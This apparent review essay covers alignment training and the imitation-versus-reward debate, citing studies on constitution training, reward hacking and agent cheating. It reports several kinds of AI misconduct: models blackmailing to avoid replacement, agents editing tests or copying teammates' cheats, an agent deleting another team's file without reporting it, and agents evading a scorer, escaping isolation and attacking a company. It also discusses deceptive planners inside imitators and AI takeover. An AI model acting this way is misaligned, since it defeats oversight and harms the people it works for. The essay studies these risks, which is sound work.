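### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training a model on scenarios that closely resemble a test can reduce misbehaviour on that test without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than a later model, Claude Opus 4.5.

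Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences shut down more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response had cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval instead.

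| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of scenarios, with about a 28th of the data. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. It was not trained on any examples of an AI turning down a chance to save itself, so it can't simply have copied the right action.

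To produce the advice, Claude drafted and revised a user's question, then wrote an answer under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow that part more closely. Skipping this final rewrite raised misconduct to 19%, close to its original rate, while skipping the revision of the question raised it only to 2%. So a model gains little from conversations about dilemmas unless the answers are good.

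Kutasov and colleagues think the dataset works because it teaches ethical reasoning, but the rewriting may have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons for them. A hospital could separate the two by having senior nurses revise the explanations in a set of triage notes without changing the ratings.

### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text about the constitution that contained no instructions to follow. Some of it was blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, including critical, neutral and favourable pieces. The rest was fiction about AIs that behave well, which narrated their thoughts. Most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

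The researchers chose this material because they think a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Pre-training data includes science fiction, in which many AIs resist being switched off. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which suggests that part of its good conduct depended on the name "Claude".

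Training on a large set of documents and stories, followed by fine-tuning on general conversations, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. More text continued to help, up to 350 million tokens. Questions and answers containing the same information taught the facts less well than documents did. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn facts mainly from documents in pre-training, and learn from conversations how to use them.

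### What other researchers found

Anthropic staff took part in both main studies, and the company has an interest in the success of methods it uses on its own products. Independent tests have confirmed some results and found limits to others.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the test on agents facing replacement, using the models that Li and colleagues had released. Qwen2.5's misconduct rate was 3.3% with the documents and 47.9% without. The documents added little for Qwen3, whose rates were 10.7% and 14.0%. They got similar results when they tried to repeat the fine-tuning themselves. This is good support for the measurements, though they reused the part of the model that Li and colleagues had trained on documents.

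The cheese results held up less well. Baines and colleagues point out that documents in praise of America might make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese conversations. To separate the two effects, let $T$ be the model's tendency to express a value, with the first sign showing whether it trained on the documents and the second whether it trained on the cheese conversations. They calculated

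$$\big[T(+,+)-T(-,+)\big]-\big[T(+,-)-T(-,-)\big]$$

which is how much more the documents change the model when the cheese conversations follow. If the documents raise pro-American answers from 20% to 50% either way, the result is zero, and the conversations haven't helped the value to spread. Across six models and two values, seven of the twelve results were above zero, one of them only marginally, and the other five could have been chance. Llama showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects "small and inconsistent".

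Another experiment tested what happens when a few demonstrations contradict the explanation. A model had to assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. It first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that shares work out fairly, and then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice and the cheapest choice later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 (2%) of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice cut this to 13%.

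This is roughly the correct inference under Bayes's rule, though it looks like a serious weakness. The other 98% of the examples fitted both aims, so every example that could distinguish between them favoured profit. Suppose the documents had made the charter a thousand times more likely than profit, and each conflicting example was twice as likely under profit as under the charter. Ten such examples would cancel the documents' advantage, and the model saw 164. A developer may still not want this outcome, because real training data contains mistakes. If a hospital's documents say that nurses order heart tracings only when the risk justifies it, but the file shows a nurse ordering one for everybody, a model trained on both will probably copy the nurse.

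Conflicting examples also weakened the protection against misconduct. For Qwen2.5 with documents, replacing 2% of the demonstrations with bad ones raised misconduct from 6% to 31%, still well below the 65% without documents. With 20% bad demonstrations, misconduct returned to its original level of 67%.

Explaining the rules was a poor substitute for demonstrating them. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Documents about all seven raised compliance with the missing two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them. Some of the apparent learning from reasons may therefore be learning from examples in the documents.

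Other developers have had mixed results. A team at Google DeepMind adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on conversations that showed good conduct improved results on all four of the team's safety tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them. But the team spent weeks on versions of the document training that damaged the model's other abilities. Sensible examples can also teach a model the wrong lesson. After training on conversations in which the assistant asked for clarification, the model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" The team didn't compare training with and without reasons, so its results support the general approach more than the value of explanations.

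OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a largely negative result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well and their reasons for doing so, and another copy on documents about AIs that behaved badly. After further training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, the two copies did about equally well on most tests of behaviour. On tasks where the model worked as an agent, neither differed clearly from a copy that was not trained on any such documents.

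Anthropic found that the effect of its constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its model had no demonstrations to connect the stories to its own conduct. OpenAI's stories also described fictional scenarios rather than explaining how the model should behave. The two findings are compatible if documents mainly help a model to interpret later training in good conduct.

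### Reciting a principle and acting on it

A model trained on a constitution may learn to recite it without following it. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less often, which suggests that they had absorbed more than the wording. But even after further training, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The Google DeepMind team's early models could list the right traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

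The ship experiment shows most clearly that a developer who only asks a model about its principles can miss that it doesn't act on them. The model with 2% conflicting examples usually chose profit, but in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed the charter. In a related version with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew.

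*Self-CTRL* (2026) has a model state the rules it follows, then rewards consistency between those rules and its answers. After training on eight of ten categories of request, the model also became more consistent in the other two. Consistency makes a model's account of itself more useful, but the stated rules may still be bad.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) makes a philosophical objection to the whole approach. Being governed by a norm means treating some considerations as irrelevant. An honest adviser doesn't weigh a client's right to know against the profit from a sale, because the profit doesn't count as a reason to deceive. On this view, a model may have a rule in mind and still treat breaking it as one disadvantage among others, which a large enough gain could outweigh. Explanatory documents wouldn't show whether a model is governed by the rule or only weighs it against other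 considerations, because they contain no evidence of what the model does when nobody is watching.

Baines and colleagues' experiment addresses part of this objection because they varied how much more the charter's choice cost. The model trained on examples that fitted both aims followed the charter about as often when the extra cost rose. When the aims conflicted in 2% of the examples, compliance fell sharply as the price rose. Training can therefore produce compliance that depends little on the size of a competing gain, at least over the range they tested, but a few conflicting examples can make it depend on that gain again.

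### Explanations and professional skill

These studies measure whether a model behaves well, but a model can be honest and restrained without being good at medicine. Training on clinical reasons has had mixed results, which can depend heavily on whether the reason comes before or after the decision.

In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from health records who would develop dementia within five years. Models trained only on the outcome had an average AUC of 0.734, where guessing gives 0.5. Models that learned to write an explanation before predicting averaged about 0.60. A clinical expert judged a sample of the explanations medically accurate.

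Su and colleagues also tested putting the prediction before the same explanation. One model's score rose from 0.738 to 0.814, compared with 0.782 when it was trained on the outcome alone. The other model's score rose from 0.676 to 0.788, compared with 0.771.

A language model had written the explanations after being given the outcome. The trained model lacked that information, just as a model copying the nurse couldn't see that a patient was pale. When the trained model explained first, it had to produce a confident account without the outcome and then base its prediction on that account. Dementia risk also depends on many weak signs combined, and a short explanation leaves most of them out. By contrast, one or two considerations may settle an ethical dilemma, which could be why reasoning first helped Claude.

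Unlike that study, *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) included explanations written by clinicians. Nurses on a telephone health line in Alberta had recorded each caller's problem, the recommended care and a reason. The models had to choose among 12 recommendations, from care at home to an immediate trip to the emergency department. The method trained a model first to write reasons, and then to predict the recommendation before explaining it. Models trained this way predicted the nurses' recommendations better than models trained on the recommendations alone, and this held whether the reasons came from the nurses or from a language model.

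This is weak evidence that the nurses' own judgement helped, because a language model wrote the reasons used in the main experiments. The published examples of the nurses' reasons, such as an earache with moderate pain, read like guideline entries rather than accounts of how a nurse weighed the case. The score also measures only agreement with the nurses.

*MedCaseReasoning* (2025) used fuller explanations from clinicians' published case reports. Fine-tuning on them made models significantly better at reaching the right diagnosis and at mentioning the considerations the clinicians had raised. The study compared the fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may have come from seeing more cases rather than from the reasoning.

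A hospital could use the design of the cheese experiment to test whether a model gains skill from learning a nurse's reasons. It would train two copies of the model on the same triage decisions but give only one of them the nurse's explanations. It would then test both on unfamiliar kinds of patient and score them on how the patients fared.

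## Safety arguments for and against staying with imitation

A hospital that scores its software on patient outcomes could also use those scores as rewards to train it. In games and mathematics, training on rewards has made systems better than the people they first imitated, so a developer who stays with imitation gives up some performance. Some AI safety researchers think this loss could be worth accepting, because a system that stays close to human ability may also stay close to human behaviour.

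### Why a bad copy may still be a safe one

Christiano argues for apprenticeship learning, in which an expert shows a system what to do instead of writing down a goal. If training goes wrong, the system may fail to learn the task, but he considers it unlikely to pursue a hostile goal instead. A bad copy of the triage nurse would rate patients badly, but nothing in the cloning formula would push it to falsify their charts to make its ratings look right. Most plans for safe AI have to keep a system behaving as intended while it becomes more capable. With apprenticeship learning, the main problem is getting high performance, and that problem grows as AI improves.

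He concentrates on a cautious version, in which the system does a task only if a person could do it in much the same way. He doesn't trust a system to infer an expert's values well enough to judge a way of working very different from the expert's own. This version avoids having to decide which of the nurse's habits are mistakes, but it again limits the system to roughly what people can do.

Imitation can even require experts to work below their best. If software that learns from a nurse has no camera, the nurse can't usefully demonstrate ratings that depend on a patient's colour. Christiano suggests that the expert could study what distinguishes the system's work from a human's, then do the task in a way that resembles the machine's work. The nurse might rate patients from the form alone and ask aloud about pallor.

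### Raising the level of the expert

Christiano's answer to the ceiling is to improve the expert. The system copies a person who has AI assistants, and the assistants learned in the same way. He calls this bootstrapping, though it has nothing to do with the formulas that psychologists fitted to clinicians. In the triage case it would work like this:

1. Train a system to copy the nurse on small tasks.
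2. Give the nurse several copies as assistants, and record how the nurse handles harder tasks with their help.
3. Train a new system to copy the nurse and assistants working together.
4. Use the new system as the assistants, and return to step 2.

The rounds don't have to be separate, since the expert could work with the latest version throughout training. The expert also has to demonstrate the assistants' jobs. A chess player would want assistants that evaluate moves and pick out the main considerations, so the player must show how to do both, as well as how to choose a move.

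AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, by copying moves from a search that used its own network. Christiano notes that in some tasks his method would reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning with an expensive and unnecessary person in the middle. The method is worth using only where the person's judgement adds something that a mechanical procedure can't.

### One round with a long medical history

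Suppose a patient arrives with 400 pages of records and the nurse has time to read 40. In the first round, ten assistants read 40 pages each and report anything important in a sentence or two. The nurse reads the reports, examines the patient and chooses a triage level. After many such cases, the hospital trains a new system to choose the level from the full record and the examination. In the next round, each of the nurse's ten assistants can read 400 pages, so the team can cover 4,000, which no nurse could do alone.

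Mistakes can build up along the way. Let $q_k$ be the chance that an assistant's report in round $k$ is badly wrong, $n$ the number of reports, and $c$ the chance that the nurse overlooks the problem when at least one report is wrong. If any overlooked mistake ruins the answer, the next system's error rate is

$$q_{k+1}=c\,\big[1-(1-q_k)^n\big]\;\approx\;n\,c\,q_k$$

With ten assistants, an initial error rate of 1% and a nurse who overlooks one problem in ten, $nc$ is 1 and the error rate stays just under 1%. If the nurse overlooks two in ten, the error rate rises to 1.9%, 3.5% and 6.0% over three rounds. These figures are optimistic because they assume the nurse makes no other mistakes and each new system copies the team perfectly. The method therefore depends on how well a person can check the assistants' work, which gets harder as the assistants take on more work.

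The team can also fail when every report is accurate. Suppose one assistant sees that the patient takes a beta blocker, and another sees that the patient's pulse is normal. A normal pulse is weak evidence against heavy bleeding in a patient on a beta blocker. But because the drug is common and the pulse is normal, neither assistant mentions what it saw, and the nurse never connects the two facts.

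In a more extreme example, a participant in the comments on Byrnes's post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* imagined a line of competent adults from a century before linear algebra existed, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. The participant thought they would never invent linear algebra, because an hour is too short to absorb the others' ideas. This objection is weaker for triage, which is easier to divide into short pieces than inventing a new branch of mathematics.

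The formula also assumes that the assistants' mistakes are independent, which they may not be if the assistants can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents, built on six leading models, could look at their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no submissions to look at, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

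Vaid's agents copied what they read but were not trained on it, so this does not test Christiano's proposal. But the experiments suggest that a hospital should remove bad work from the assistants' shared files, because marking it as rejected may not stop it from spreading.

### Steps that come with reasons

Abbeel and Ng's method guarantees that a learner does about as well as the expert over a whole run of a task, but single steps are harder to compare. A learner can easily tell whether a patient recovered or got worse, but it may not be able to tell whether ordering a scan before giving a blood thinner was a good decision.

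Christiano therefore proposes training on "justified actions", where each step comes with an explanation of why it is desirable. The nurse might write that the scan should come first because the pain feels like tearing, and a blood thinner would be dangerous if the aorta is torn. A Go program could explain its moves without words, by predicting which groups of stones will survive. A second system could learn to criticise the proposed steps, and a person could take either role while an AI took the other.

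In the medical history example, each assistant could quote the page that supports its report, so the nurse would overlook fewer mistakes, which lowers $c$. But experts often leave out the decisions that matter, as the colonoscopy surgeons did, and a bad answer can come with an explanation that looks sound, as in the dementia study. Justifying actions helps only if a reviewer can catch a bad justification more easily than a bad action.

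### The case that a good imitator is safe

Christiano's argument concerns imperfect copies. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a very capable imitator would also be safe, at least in the sense that it would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell apart from a person. Imitators are trained to be indistinguishable from people, so success at the training task makes such behaviour less likely.

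Cohen and Hutter then answer six opposing arguments, most of which involve a goal-seeking process inside the imitator taking control of it. One argument is that predicting people well requires decisions about what to think about. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so the process making them might seek power. Cohen and Hutter reply that the choices of such a process would never have had a visible effect outside a computation that ends once the prediction is made. The simplest account of its situation is that its choices have no effects beyond that computation, so it would have no reason to try to influence the world.

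A related argument is that an AI must contain a working planner to simulate a person's planning. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. They add that human planning, which is a bit lazy, is very different from planning that uses every available resource.

The best-known of the six is about deception. A planner inside the network might behave well during training to avoid being changed, then follow its own aims once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter object that an accurate imitator must also contain a part that computes what a person would do. During training, the planner only lets that part's answer through, which they say takes no intelligence, so training would tend to replace the planner with something that always lets the answer through. They are less sure of this reply than of others because it depends on how the network is built.

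The remaining arguments are more exotic. One is that an imitator might infer that it is a character in a story about a superintelligence. But a human author can't write a plan that would actually take over the world, so an imitator of human authors wouldn't produce one either. Christiano offers another argument, which he thinks might be right. An ideal predictor might give weight to the possibility that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data, and so predict that they will insert a harmful "mistake" at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter think this explanation is too complicated for a predictor to favor.

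### Copying a planner without its limits

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that even quite ordinary imitation learners could be dangerous. People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible learner that favours simple explanations should learn something like planning too, but probably not exactly as humans do it. If a person plans only a limited distance ahead, or wants only a limited amount of something, the AI might learn the planning without the limit. It could then seek power or resources as a means to its ends.

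Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner must account for all its data, and that people don't behave like planners who would seize control of the world just to be sure of a result. If a small change would make the model fit people's behavior better, training should make that change. They also think a model would be odd if it imitated people in most situations and planned without limits in a few.

This answer works when the data contains choices that would reveal the difference, but sometimes it contains none. Suppose the nurse thinks only about the current shift. Redesigning the staff rota would take an hour and save five minutes a day, so it would take 12 days to recover the time. A planner with no time limit would do it, but the nurse has no authority over the rota, so the records contain no such choice. Both kinds of planner fit the triage file equally well, and their behavior would start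 to differ only after the hospital gave the software access to the rota.

Cohen and Hutter could point out that a vast range of human text, used as training data, includes examples of how people with authority over rotas behave. Krueger's worry is therefore most serious for a system that learned from narrow records and has powers that its experts lacked. Among other reasons for doubt, Krueger notes that the copy's errors may be harmless and that developers could choose kinds of model that can't plan. He ends up very unsure how much the problem matters.

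### Copying what people want for themselves

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning with Ng, is concerned about the risks of successful imitation. In *AI Regulation*, Russell (2023) told the US Senate that language models learn to imitate people and "probably absorb all-too-human goals in the process". He added in a written statement that nobody can determine what those goals are.

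In a talk that year, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell argued that "imitation learning is not alignment" because some human goals refer to the person who has them. People share other goals, such as limiting climate change, and it doesn't matter who does the work. But a person who wants coffee wants to drink it, and a robot that copied this goal would want the coffee for itself. Similarly, a robot that copied a person's desire to rule the world would want to be the ruler.

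The triage nurse has both kinds of goal. The nurse wants sick patients treated, but may also want to avoid blame and keep the job. A model trained to imitate the nurse could learn all of these goals from what the nurse does and writes. The models that leaked data or endangered people to avoid replacement fit Russell's concern, especially since Kutasov and colleagues suspect that stories about AIs resisting shutdown contributed to this behavior. But reward training had also shaped many of those models, so they are not clear evidence that imitation caused it.

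Russell's alternative is an "assistance game" of the kind Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied. Russell says a machine in such a game would defer to people, act cautiously where it doesn't know their preferences, and have a reason to let them switch it off, because their choice gives it information. The machine would still have to infer people's values from their behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do this from observation alone.

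Cohen and Hutter's argument is a partial reply to Russell, since people have always had selfish ambitions and none has gained total control. But it assumes that the copy has roughly a person's means. A copy that works much faster than a person, or in a thousand places at once, has opportunities that no ambitious person ever had. Christiano's bootstrapping raises the same difficulty. There is no historical record of how a nurse behaves with thousands of tireless assistants, so the fact that no person has taken over the world is weaker evidence that a copy of that team would be safe. This safety argument becomes less applicable as bootstrapping improves performance.

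### Why rewards invite cheating

A model trained with rewards doesn't have to imitate the expert closely. Verma writes that it is limited instead by "what the reward can recognize as good". This allows reward hacking, which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

Suppose a programming model works honestly in 98% of its attempts and passes the tests in 30% of those. In the other 2% it cheats, perhaps by editing the tests, and passes 90% of the time. If each round of training makes the model favour each approach in proportion to how often it passed, the odds of cheating triple every round, and cheating rises from 2% of attempts to 62% after four rounds. More skill at honest work would slow this down, and a check that caught the cheats would reverse it.

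Plain cloning doesn't create this pressure to cheat, since a faithful copy cheats about as often as the experts it imitates. But a developer who trains a model to imitate only its own successful attempts reintroduces the pressure, because those attempts include any that succeeded by cheating.

Training can also teach a model to aim at the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. For each version, they fine-tuned one copy on documents that made a claim about what the automated grader rewards, and a second copy on documents that claimed the opposite. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a programming task.

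Late in the run, the model's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A version from this stage broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks a high score behaves just like one that shares their aims. More training on the same scores can't separate the two. Højmark and colleagues point out that the two models behave differently when the grader is flawed or absent, which is when developers most need the model to behave well.

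### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of its safety tests on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The 20 models varied enormously:

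| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

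These rates are rough estimates. According to Faisal, the true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of neighbouring models means little, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

The rates don't isolate the effect of rewards, because developers train models like these on both human text and rewards, and don't publish versions that differ only in the reward training. But some of the most capable models cheat least, which is evidence against the idea that reward training inevitably produces frequent cheating. Efroni warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating, and so plants loopholes in the tasks and detects automatically when a model uses them. A low rate is still only partly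 reassuring, because software used in a hospital, for example, might find loopholes that nobody planted, and this method wouldn't detect their use.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it also found cheating in all of its tests of ability. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

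### When nobody can check the result

The choice is hardest for work like advising a worried patient or planning a hospital's next ten years, where nobody can reliably tell a good result from a bad one. Supporters of imitation can argue that a demonstration doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge the answer. The copy learns from an expert's attempt to do the task well and isn't rewarded for impressing a judge. Christiano expects more and more of the work people want done to lack clear external rewards, and suspects that relying on such rewards won't stay safe as AI improves. With imitation, though, the copy also learns the expert's mistaken beliefs, and bootstrapping can correct them only as far as people can check the steps.

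Supporters of training with rewards can reply that good work is often easier to recognise than to produce. But when human judges can't tell good work from work that only looks good, training on their approval favours whatever persuades them, and a persuasive wrong answer may do more harm than an expert's honest mistake.

Byrnes doubts that imitation can be both safe and sufficient. *Foom & Doom 2* credits imitation with making today's language models easy to steer towards helpful and honest behaviour, and predicts that future AI based on reinforcement learning will treat people as a resource to manipulate. The discussion under his other post explains why developers might move away from imitation anyway. If millions of models were sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years to develop new sciences, something would have to determine which new ideas they kept. If they kept whatever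 seemed right, errors would accumulate. If they kept what worked, results would gradually replace human examples as the main influence on them, and the decency they learned from people would fade.

One participant in that discussion was more hopeful, and thought careful training in good character would more likely than not survive such a process. Another observed that people also pursue narrow goals with clear feedback, but often notice when succeeding at them conflicts with what they care about.

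Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict AI that plans over long periods to maximise a reward, and to treat imitators more lightly. The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply to the leading language models, which are first trained to imitate and then trained on rewards. A regulator would have to decide how much reward training a model can have before the safety case for imitation no longer applies to it.
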